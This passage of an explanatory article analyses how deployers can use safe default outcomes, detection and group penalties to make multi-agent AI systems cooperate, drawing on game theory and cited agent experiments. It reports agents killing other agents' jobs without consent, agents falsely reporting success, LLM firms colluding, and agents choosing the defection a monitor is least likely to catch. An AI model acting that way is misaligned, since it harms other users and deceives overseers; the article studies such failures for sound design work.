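# Safe default outcomes and equilibrium in multi-agent AI deployments

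## What a safe default is

A safe default is an outcome that the operator of several AI agents chooses in advance and imposes whenever the agents' combined actions fall outside what the operator has approved. Engineers have long used such fallbacks. A railway signal, for example, shows red when its circuit fails. But an agent that pursues goals and knows about the fallback can take it into account when choosing what to do. The fallback therefore changes what each agent stands to gain by behaving well or badly, in addition to keeping a bad combination of actions from taking effect. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out these changes.

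Suppose two firms rent time on the same computing cluster, and each has an AI agent that books its jobs for the night. Each agent can request half the cluster or all of it. The cluster's owner hosts both agents and has announced that it will accept both bookings if both agents request half. Otherwise it will cancel both, and the machines will sit idle until morning. The owner is the *deployer*, the party that runs the agents and decides what follows from their actions. A *joint action* is one action from each agent, here the pair of requests. The *approved set* contains the joint actions that the deployer allows, here only the one in which both agents request half. The safe default is the idle night that follows any other joint action.

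The cluster is invented, but agents have already shared resources badly in tests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of four to sixteen agents, each serving one researcher, that shared an overnight budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best achievable value, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents 12%. With the same models, a single agent serving every researcher reached 64% and 32%. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent. But in the larger teams most agents never acted at all, and a penalty for taking too much would not have changed that.

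### Why safe agents do not make a safe group

Making each agent safe does not guarantee a safe outcome when they work together. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case measured on a live cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of those services, a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the running services before the canary existed. B read the service's current version before A had repaired it, and built the canary from that faulty version. A then fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still contained the faulty software. It would have been sound if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order.

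Neither repairing a service nor copying one is forbidden, so checking A or B alone would not have caught the problem, which arose only from the two actions combined.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a different failure among agents with a common goal. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The task traded safety against cost, and the safety score was the share of true sepsis cases the program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent; with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Much of the loss came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents keeping to their own modules and leaving overall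 safety to others. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification, a division of labour that doesn't depend on penalties.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of these experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A sceptic could still blame the outcomes on remaining flaws in each agent. The theoretical argument does not have this weakness, but it needs a few definitions first.

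*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides multi-agent failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as price fixing by sellers. A safe default can in principle block the results of any of these, but as an incentive it matters most in conflict, where each agent gains from doing what hurts the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current training does not prepare language-model agents for strategic interactions with competing or adversarial agents.

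### The game and its outcome function

Each agent *i* chooses one action from its own list, and all agents choose at once. The joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) records their choices. Agent *i*'s *payoff*, *uᵢ*(*a*), is a number that is higher the more the agent prefers the result. Preferring a result need not involve feelings or an inner life. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) uses "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour, which is sufficient for the mathematics.

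A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. In symbols, *a*\* is an equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every action *b* that it could take instead,

*uᵢ*(*a*\*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*b*, *a*\*₋ᵢ),

where *a*\*₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged actions of the others. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used in their experiments. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

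| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

On the cluster, an agent cooperates by asking for half the machines and defects by asking for all of them. If the owner had no rule, a lone defector would get all the machines (a payoff of 3) and leave its partner none (0), while two defectors would interfere with each other and each finish a little work (1). Agent 1 does better by defecting whether agent 2 cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same holds for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Games with this conflict between individual gain and collective welfare are called *social dilemmas*. The six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in the unmodified versions of these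 games.

At least in theory, this trap can also catch agents that are not simply selfish, and two agents that are each almost perfectly aligned can still produce a terrible result together. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two agents each choose a quality between 0 and 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as its weaker half. People care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, split evenly in a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium has both agents at quality 0 with a payoff of 2 each. A longer scale of qualities can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to the human goal, but the outcome is still terrible.

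A deployer who cannot count on the agents' goals can still change what their actions lead to. Economists study such changes under the name of mechanism design. In the formulation of Leonid Hurwicz, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out, participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. With AI agents the inputs are usually actions. Write *o*(*a*) for the ordinary outcome of joint action *a*, *S* for the approved set and *d* for the default. The *outcome function* *g* is then

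*g*(*a*) = *o*(*a*) if *a* is in *S*, and *g*(*a*) = *d* otherwise.

Suppose the deployer approves only mutual cooperation, and the default pays each agent 0. Three of the four cells change:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If an agent expects its partner to cooperate, it now gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, whereas defecting used to get it 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore now a *cooperative equilibrium*, an equilibrium in which the agents reach the outcome that is better for all of them. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent facing a defector gets 0 whatever it does. The table also assumes that the deployer recognises every unapproved joint action and never cancels an approved one by mistake.

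### Bans, fines and instructions

A default is easy to confuse with more familiar ways of controlling agents. The simplest of these is to remove an action from an agent's options. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) studies rules of this type. A "social law" restricts each agent to a list of allowed actions, and a "convention" is the extreme case that leaves exactly one joint action. If the owner of the cluster can remove the option of asking for everything, the agents no longer face a dilemma and there is no incentive left to analyse.

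Separate lists are imprecise, though, because they permit every combination of the actions on them. Suppose two maintenance agents each look after one server, and each server is the other's backup. Either agent may restart its server, but they must not both do so in the same minute. If "restart" is on both lists, the double restart is possible. If it is removed from one list, that agent can never restart its server. An approved set of combinations can exclude the double restart and keep the other three. Similarly, a request for all the machines on the cluster might be sensible on a night when the other firm needs none.

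Fines look more attractive than the default, but they require the owner to know who defected. If the owner deducts 2 from the payoff of any agent that defects, a lone defector ends with 1 and two defectors end with −1 each. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, which the default does not achieve, and agents that cooperate are not penalized. Often, though, the owner sees only the joint result, and in the canary case it is hard to say that either agent was at fault.

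Economists studied this problem in the theory of teams. Holmstrom (1982) argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that when an employer observes total output but not individual effort, someone must administer rewards that do not add up to what the team produced. Border (2004) explains in lecture notes on the article that because nobody knows who shirked, a fall in output has to reduce every member's reward by enough to deter that member from shirking. For *n* members, the total cut must be about *n* times what one member gains by shirking a little. Near the efficient level of effort, however, the output lost is only about as large as that one gain. If the members always share exactly what they produce, the cuts are therefore too small to make efficient effort an equilibrium. Border's remedy is to pay each member a fixed sum if the team meets its target and nothing otherwise, and to let the remainder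 go to waste.

The cancelled bookings are a payment rule of that form. The deployer has the role Holmstrom gave the employer, who is outside the team and willing to destroy value. In the example, cancellation destroys value because one or other firm could have used the idle machines. The default may also harm agents that did nothing wrong. The payoffs above don't show this, because a cooperator with a defecting partner was getting 0 anyway. But if there were a third firm whose agent made a modest request and would have received its share regardless, that firm would lose a night's work when the bookings were cancelled.

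Finally, the deployer could just tell the agents to cooperate. Tennenholtz observed that the theory of social laws had assumed obedience, and that agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to follow the instruction gets 3 by ignoring it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with enforcement in simulated markets where pairs of language-model firms tend to divide the trade between them. Without any governance, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce this, but publicly declared sanctions, which a separate program applied based on evidence from the market, reduced it to 5.6%. The experiment is evidence that consequences matter, but it did not test a default that replaces the whole outcome,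 because the sanctions left the firms' decisions in place.

Instructions can help. In another environment that Paliskara and colleagues built, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and a set of plain instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. But the instruction to insist on a same-day visit also served the agent's own patient. Instructions alone look weak when an agent has to give something up to follow them.

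### What deployers use as defaults

The simplest default is a *halt*, in which nothing further happens. Official advice tends to favour this. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish. According to Autokaam, the guidance also calls for vendors to build agents that stop and escalate to people.

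A *rollback* goes further and undoes what the agents have already done. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that comes close to the outcome function above. It holds back an agent's external effects until the whole task passes validation, and aborts the task if validation fails. Not everything can be held back or undone. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring a saved state resets an agent's memory but does not recall an email or cancel a booking. Rollback can also increase token use. When Lyu and colleagues applied a standard abort-and-retry scheme from databases to agents competing for the same resources, it aborted almost once per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time.

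When stopping is dangerous, the deployer substitutes a *cautious action*. For example, a vehicle brakes gently and pulls over, or a trading agent places the smallest order allowed. Programs that make such substitutions before an action takes effect are called shields. *Throttling* is a milder default in which the agents continue with less money, time or computing power. The cluster owner, for instance, might give each firm a quarter of the machines instead of none.

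The last common form is a *human decision*. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore, describes arrangements in which an agent works alone until something goes wrong or the stakes are high, for instance when it is about to delete a database or make a large payment. A person must then approve the step. The default here is a pause, and the reviewer decides what follows. The outcome for the agents is therefore uncertain, and an agent that expects reviewers to approve whatever they are sent has little reason to avoid review. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale, which is one reason to want automatic defaults as well.

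Whatever form the default takes, somebody has to bear the loss. The owner of the cluster could cancel both bookings or only the smaller firm's. The *consequence rule* is the clause that determines which happens. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) isolates the effect of this rule by varying it while keeping the agents and their task the same.

### Safe for whom

"Safe" here means acceptable to the deployer. An idle cluster damages nothing, and a paused payment can go out tomorrow. Whether the agents mind these outcomes is a separate question, and the deployer may not know the answer. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* assumes that the designer does not know the agents' preferences. The 0 in the second table was an assumption about the agents, and it does not follow from an idle night being safe for the deployer.

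Suppose agent 2 works for a firm that is ahead of its rival and would gladly lose a night if the rival loses one too. The cancelled night might then be worth 2.5 to agent 2, while mutual cooperation is worth only 2. Agent 2 does better by asking for the whole cluster and having both bookings cancelled, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The rule and the machines haven't changed, and the default still blocks every unapproved combination, but it no longer gives agent 2 a reason to cooperate.

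## When a default makes cooperation an equilibrium

The firm that would gladly lose a night defects because the default is worth more to it than cooperation. The general condition for an equilibrium rests on the same comparison. Take an approved joint action *a*\*, and suppose agent *i* switches to some other action *b* while the others keep theirs. If the new combination is also approved, it takes effect and the agent gets *uᵢ*(*b*, *a*\*₋ᵢ). Otherwise the default replaces it and the agent gets *dᵢ*, whatever the default is worth to that agent. So *a*\* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every agent *i*,

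- *uᵢ*(*a*\*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*b*, *a*\*₋ᵢ) for every switch *b* that stays inside the approved set, and
- *uᵢ*(*a*\*) ≥ *dᵢ*, if the agent has any switch that leads outside it.

These conditions don't include the ordinary payoff of an unapproved combination, so the payoff of 3 that a lone defector would have received no longer matters. A fine must exceed the gain from defecting, so whoever sets it must know roughly how large that gain is. By contrast, a default that always takes effect only has to be worse for each agent than cooperating.

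The default needn't be much worse than cooperation. Cooperation on the cluster is worth 2 to each agent, so a default worth 1 to each works as well as one worth 0. Two defectors got 1 each when there was no rule, so the owner can sustain cooperation with a default no worse for the agents than mutual defection.

The condition has to hold for each agent separately. If the default is worth 2.5 to agent 2, as it was to the firm ahead of its rival, the condition fails only for agent 2. Every equilibrium then ends with an idle cluster, and agent 1 cannot prevent this by cooperating.

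The choice of approved set matters as much as the default. Suppose the owner notices that firm 2 sometimes needs few machines, and so also approves the combination in which agent 1 asks for everything and agent 2 for half. Agent 1 can then move from mutual cooperation to that combination and get 3 instead of 2 without triggering the default, so a harsher default would not help. The owner would instead have to limit approval of that combination to nights when firm 2 has no use for its half.

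### Imperfect detection

The analysis so far assumes that the owner recognises every unapproved combination. Let the *detection rate* *q* be the probability that the owner recognises such a combination and imposes the default. With probability 1 − *q*, the defection goes through. Because the outcome of defecting is now uncertain, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. The usual assumption is that agents compare average payoffs.

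If its partner cooperates, a defector gets the default, worth *d*, with probability *q*, and 3 otherwise. Its average payoff is *qd* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*(3 − *d*). Cooperating pays 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

*q* ≥ 1/(3 − *d*).

For cooperation to be an equilibrium, the owner has to catch at least a third of defections when the default is worth 0, half when it is worth 1, and all of them when it is worth 2. If the default is worth more than 2, no detection rate is high enough. If it is worth −7, catching one defection in ten is enough.

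The 1 in the numerator is what a defector gains if nobody notices, so the owner now needs to know how large that gain could be. If a deadline makes the whole cluster worth 10 to firm 1 for one night, the owner needs a detection rate of 80% with a default worth 0. A rate that is more than enough on ordinary nights may be too low on a night when a firm has much more to gain.

The value of *q* depends on how the agent defects as well as on the monitoring. An agent with several ways to defect will look for the one that the owner is least likely to notice, so the formula has to hold for that one. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a human case. Wells Fargo rewarded its branch managers for selling customers additional products and measured their performance daily. When the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them.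 These accounts improved the managers' measured performance but earned the bank almost nothing.

### False alarms

The owner can also cancel bookings that it had approved, for instance because a faulty log shows a request for half the cluster as a request for all of it. Let *f* be the rate of such *false alarms*. Mutual cooperation then pays 2(1 − *f*) + *fd*, which is 2 − *f*(2 − *d*). Setting this against the defector's average gives the full condition:

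*q*(3 − *d*) − *f*(2 − *d*) ≥ 1.

Suppose the owner catches half of all defections and wrongly cancels one approved night in ten. The table gives an agent's average payoffs when its partner cooperates.

| Worth of the default | Agent cooperates | Agent defects | Cost of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −4 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 6 |

A default worth 1 would be just low enough to sustain cooperation if there were no false alarms, but false alarms make it fail. The mildest default that works here is worth 0.75. An owner unsure of the agents' payoffs might well want a harsher one as a margin of safety, but the harsher the default, the more each false alarm hurts agents that cooperated.

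How much harshness can achieve depends on the gap between the two rates. The condition can be rewritten as

(*q* − *f*)(2 − *d*) ≥ 1 − *q*.

If the alarm goes off more often for defectors (*q*) than for cooperators (*f*), a bad enough default makes cooperation an equilibrium. If the two rates are equal, making the default worse has no effect. When *q* is only slightly larger than *f*, the default can make cooperation an equilibrium but leave the agents worse off than if there were no rule. With *q* at 20% and *f* at 15%, for example, the default must be worth −14 or less to sustain cooperation. False alarms then bring each cooperator's average down to −0.4 or lower, whereas the agents would have got 1 each by defecting with no rule in place.

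The ideal is a test that a compliant agent cannot fail. In one of Holmström's examples, a worker's output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the required effort is *e*, output below *e* proves that the worker slacked. The employer can set any punishment for such output, because a worker who complies will never receive it. Some software checks also cannot flag a compliant agent. If two agents each ask for half the machines in a cluster, their requests cannot exceed the cluster's total, so an owner who adds them correctly will get no false alarms.

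Most measurements are noisier. The economist James Mirrlees studied noise that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and concluded that the employer can get as close as it likes to the ideal result if it keeps relaxing the standard while making the punishment harsher. Holmström calls this conclusion paradoxical. The formula above produces the same effect. Suppose the cluster's owner cannot read the requests and must infer them from a noisy measure of load, and that a defection raises the average reading by one standard deviation. The owner cancels the night if the reading is too far above the cooperative average.

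| Cancel when the reading is above average by | False alarms | Detection | Default must be worth at most | Average loss to a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 15.9% | −4.2 | 0.14 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.3% | −43.7 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the owner misses almost every defection. But a cancelled night is strong evidence of a defection, because an extreme reading is about 17 times as likely after a defection as without one. Cooperators lose less on average, even though the penalty is enormous.

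I would not build a deployment on the last row, a reader might think, and Holmström agrees that the example is "extremely unrealistic".

The scheme needs punishments of unlimited severity, but a firm can lose only so much from a cancelled night. It also needs an agent that cannot see how it is doing. Holmström describes a salesperson who is far below a monthly target near the end of the month and delays sales to get a head start on the next. Any all-or-nothing default has this weakness, because an agent that can tell it has already left the approved set has no further reason to hold back that night. A throttle that tightens with each excess request would preserve some incentive.

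### Penalising a whole group

The load reading also doesn't show who defected. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* studies this problem, which a small numerical example can illustrate.

Two agents produce something jointly. Each chooses an effort level *e*, which adds 10*e* to the value of the output and costs the agent 5*e*². The pair does best when each puts in one unit of effort. The output is then worth 20, each agent bears a cost of 5, and the pair is left with 10. If they split the output equally, each ends with 5. If only one agent halves its effort, the output falls to 15 and its share to 7.5, but its cost falls to 1.25, so it ends with 6.25. Both agents have this incentive, and in equilibrium both work at half effort and end with 3.75.

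Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. At the best effort level, one more unit of effort burdens an agent by exactly as much as it adds to the output. An agent will therefore choose that level only if it receives the full value of whatever it adds. Both agents would have to receive the full value of the same addition, but that value can only be paid out once. Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, and a rule might have jumps. The full proof relies on the need to deter every member at once, and it also covers rules with jumps.

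Border's all-or-nothing payment, a form of group penalty, does work. Here each agent receives 10 if the output reaches 20, and nothing if it falls short. An agent that slackens while its partner works fully now loses its entire pay to save at most 5 in effort. Full effort is an equilibrium, and no output goes to waste as long as both agents keep to it. (So is no effort at all, since neither agent could profitably reach the target alone.)

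鵜野 (2024) points out in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this literature, that the penalty works for a team of any size if output depends only on effort. That no longer holds when accidents also affect output. If ten agents each make an innocent slip on 2% of nights, and any slip triggers the default, the group loses about 18% of its nights. Each agent may still do best by cooperating, but cooperation is worth less to all of them.

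Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to their share of a team's reward as the theory assumes. An agent could pay a fee, and give up a private reward of 0.35, to uncover a danger hidden from its partner. Avoiding the danger was worth 1 to the team, and Malenfant varied how much of that the agent received. Paying is in the agent's own interest only if its share is at least 0.35 plus the fee. With equal shares of 0.5, the fee can be at most 0.15, although the pair gains from any fee up to 0.65.

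GPT-5.6 Sol switched from not paying to paying at a point very close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013 across nine fees, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly as well. Claude Fable 5 departed from the prediction, paying in 97.9% of the cases where paying was against its interest. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and it sometimes said it accepted the loss for the sake of the partner's safety. A default may still be needed, because the partner in this test followed a script. When Malenfant let the models play the whole game, Fable 5 paid in only 5.6% of cases at a fee of 0.15. A deployer therefore shouldn't count on generosity observed in one setting, and should expect some models to cooperate only when it is in their interest. Because the experiment had no group penalty, it supports Holmström's diagnosis more than his remedy.

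### Who gains from a failure

The agents, however, won't want to enforce this remedy. Suppose the output is 19 instead of 20. The rule requires the agents to forgo all of it, but both would then rather drop the rule and split the 19. If they expect to do so, the penalty won't deter them. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that the team therefore has to bring in an outsider who is promised the output whenever the target is missed and who will hold the agents to that promise.

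The outsider will also want the agents to fail. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) raised this objection and offered it as a reason why firms more often pay for supervision than use group penalties, which would be cheaper. In 鵜野's version, the outsider secretly offers one agent slightly more than its normal pay to fall just short. In the example, it could offer agent 2 a payment of 11 to work at 0.9 instead of 1. The output is then 19, and the outsider keeps 8 after paying agent 2, whereas it would have received nothing if the agents had succeeded. Agent 2 ends with about 7 instead of 5, while agent 1 works fully for no pay and loses 5. Hiring a second outsider to guard against the first only creates another party that can make such a deal.

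The danger is more direct on the cluster. The owner runs the monitoring, and if it resells cancelled nights to a third customer, it also profits from every cancellation. It could then cause more cancellations without bribing anyone, by being less careful about false alarms.

Economists have proposed several ways to keep the outsider from cheating. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a payment scheme that leaves it no reason to cheat. According to 鵜野, the agents in Gaynor's argument can see the output and then dismiss the outsider. Under the group penalty, no agent would fall short on its own, so a shortfall is evidence of a secret deal. This inference depends on the assumption that output has no random component. The dismissal must also cost the outsider more than the 8 it made, which means paying it something for success or dismissing it before it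 collects.

Rasmusen removes the outsider and replaces the lost output with a gamble. Suppose that after a shortfall to 15 the two agents toss a coin, and the winner takes the 15 plus another 20 from the loser. On average each gets 7.5, the same as under equal sharing, so an agent indifferent to risk still slacks. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would rather work and get its 10 for certain. In larger teams the penalty can fall on one random "scapegoat" or, in what Rasmusen calls a "massacre", on everyone except one random winner. If any scheme that keeps all the output in the team can sustain full effort, the massacre can too, because it is the riskiest gamble available. The agents must be unable to cancel the gamble after seeing the output. Rasmusen suggests imposing it automatically and immediately, which is easier for software than for a firm. But the scheme depends on the agents' aversion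 to risk, and a deployer may know even less about that than about their other preferences.

Better measurement looks more promising to a deployer that keeps detailed logs. Under Holmström's "informativeness principle", an additional signal improves an incentive scheme if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. A record of which agent sent an oversized request clearly does. Several measures of the joint result may be enough even without such records. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, shows that with *n* agents, a scheme can generally sustain efficient effort while sharing out all the output and destroying none if and only if the number of separate measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by *n* − 1. Three agents with one effort choice each therefore need two measures, while two such agents need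 three.

If they aren't, the owner should at least not profit from the default. One advantage of leaving the machines idle overnight is that the owner earns no revenue from it.

### Laws that agents have no reason to break

All these schemes need someone to notice a violation and act on it. Other rules hold without penalties because agents have no reason to break them. Tennenholtz called these stable social laws, where a social law gives each agent a list of allowed actions.

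Tennenholtz's agents judge an action by its worst case, which suits an agent that must deliver a result it has promised its user. A law is *useful* for a target payoff *t* if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees it at least *t* as long as the other agent obeys. It is *stable* if, in addition, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the allowed ones do, and all of an agent's allowed actions guarantee it the same amount. Without the last requirement, an agent would ignore the allowed actions that guarantee it less, and the law would not describe its behaviour.

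Such a law can succeed where an exact instruction fails. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose among four investments. Agent 2's payoffs depend on agent 1's choice as follows, and agent 1's payoffs depend on agent 2's choice in a similar way.

| Agent 2 chooses | If agent 1 chooses A | If agent 1 chooses B | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
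| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer tells agent 1 to choose A, agent 2 can exploit this by choosing D. If the designer tells agent 1 to choose B, agent 2 can exploit that by choosing C. But if the law only forbids C and D, agent 2 doesn't know whether it will face A or B, and either violation might leave it with nothing. Agent 1's freedom to choose between A and B therefore deters agent 2 from breaking the law. A designer could also try to get this effect by telling agents to choose at random with fixed probabilities, but it is harder to oversee, because an overseer can check an action against a list but can't check whether an agent really chose at random.

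The protection depends on the agents' caution. An agent that compares average payoffs will break the law if it thinks its partner chooses B more than half the time, because it then expects more than 1 from C. Two copies of one model might predict each other well enough for this to matter.

Some games also have no stable law, and where one exists, it can be hard to find. Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows. Checking a proposed law is quick, and so is the search when one agent has far fewer actions than the other.

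In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable law is the one that requires both agents to defect. A law that requires cooperation fails because a defector is guaranteed 3 against an obedient partner. If the cluster's owner reliably cancels every unapproved night by default, and an idle night is worth 0 to both agents, that guarantee drops to 0, while obeying the law guarantees 2. The law that requires cooperation is then stable, even for agents that consider only the worst case.

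## Why bad equilibria can survive the default

Cancelling every unapproved night lets an agent safely rely on a partner that obeys the law. But an agent whose partner is already defecting gets an idle night whatever it requests, so it gains nothing by switching alone. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, even though both agents would get 2 if they switched together.

A harsher default doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If each agent lost 7 from an idle night, an agent with a defecting partner would lose 7 whatever it did. The severity of the default matters only to an agent that thinks its partner might cooperate.

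### Weak dominance

This bad equilibrium is fragile. Cooperating yields a payoff of 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, while defecting always yields 0. Cooperating therefore *weakly dominates* defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. An agent that sees any chance of its partner cooperating should cooperate too.

Some economists think it is enough to assume that agents avoid dominated actions. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, assume only this and regard it as common ground in decision theory. Palfrey and Srivastava, in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, assume that agents never use weakly dominated actions in equilibrium. They show that when each agent's payoffs depend only on its own private information, a designer can take any rule that gives agents no reason to lie and make its result the only equilibrium outcome. This holds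 much less generally when one agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to the others.

An agent that reads the payoff table will therefore cooperate, but one that learns by trial and error may never find out that it should. Suppose both agents have settled on defecting, and each tries cooperation at random on one night in a hundred. Almost every trial ends in an idle night, just as defecting would have. Both agents try cooperation on the same night only once in ten thousand nights, or about every 27 years. Cooperation is also worth only 0.02 more on average than defection, so a slight inconvenience, such as splitting jobs into smaller batches, can make defecting the better choice.

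*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) cites work by Cabrales and Ponti on a mechanism that relies on agents discarding weakly dominated actions. Evolutionary dynamics, in which actions with higher payoffs gradually spread, could lead to the wrong equilibrium, but agents that always switched to their best response reached the right one. Maskin and Sjostrom suggest that explaining the mechanism may be an important part of designing it, for instance by pointing out which action is dominated, which takes one sentence in a language model's prompt.

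### When a lone cooperator loses

Explanation is less effective when mutual defection is a *strict* equilibrium, in which an agent that switches alone ends up worse off. One way to create such an equilibrium is to approve mutual defection as well. The owner might have a good reason to do so: two oversized jobs interfere with each other, but they finish a little work and damage nothing. If the owner only wants to stop one firm from shutting out the other, the payoffs become:

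| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a defector now gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. More generally, mutual defection is strict whenever the default is worth less than 1. If an agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating pays 2*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) on average and defecting pays *dp* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if

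*p* > (1 − *d*)/(3 − 2*d*).

A harsher default makes cooperation riskier, because a lone cooperator suffers the default too. The agent needs to be more than a third sure that its partner will cooperate when the default is worth 0, and about 45% sure when it is worth −4.

Imperfect detection has a similar effect even if the owner approves only mutual cooperation. Suppose the owner recognises an unapproved combination with probability *q*. An agent with a defecting partner then faces the default with that probability whether it cooperates or defects. Otherwise, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so defecting is better by 1 − *q* on average. The value of the default cancels out, so no default, however harsh, can remove the bad equilibrium.

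It can, however, reduce the confidence that cooperation requires, which is now (1 − *q*)/(*q*(2 − *d*)).

| Detection rate | Confidence needed if the default is worth 0 | Confidence needed if it is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 13% | 6% |

When the default was worth 0, a detection rate of one third was just enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. But the first row shows that an agent with any doubt about its partner should still defect.

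### How much confidence cooperation takes

Game theorists call an equilibrium *payoff-dominant* if it is better for all the agents than the other equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to take either action. If cooperating is worthwhile only when an agent is more than 50% confident that its partner will cooperate, mutual defection is risk-dominant even though mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant.

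The two criteria conflict in Malenfant's game of hidden dangers when neither agent follows a script. Each agent either answers an easy question of its own for the private reward of 0.35 or pays a fee of 0.10 to look up which option in its partner's case is unsafe. An agent that looks can post an anonymous warning. Each agent then chooses an option for its own case. Choosing the best safe option earns 0.15, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

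Assume that agents pass on and follow every warning, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. The payoffs to one agent are then:

| | Partner looks up | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent looks up** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Agent answers its own question** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The bonus works like a group penalty, since both agents lose it if either fails. It is an equilibrium for both agents to look up, since one that stops loses 0.05, and also for neither to, since one that starts loses 0.45. An agent that looks up always loses 0.45 (the fee plus the reward it gives up) and gains 0.50 only if its partner also looks up. It should therefore look up only if it is at least 90% confident that its partner will.

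In the basic version, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol always looked up and always succeeded. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 looked up 90% of the time and succeeded in 77.8% of episodes. Teams of Claude Fable 5 looked up 26.7% of the time and never succeeded. The best of fourteen open-weight models, OLMo3.1-32B, succeeded in 27.3% of episodes. Fable 5 followed the required answer format only about half the time and rarely passed on what it had found, so not every failure was a strategic choice.

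Malenfant then varied the fee. The last three columns show how often each model looked up the danger.

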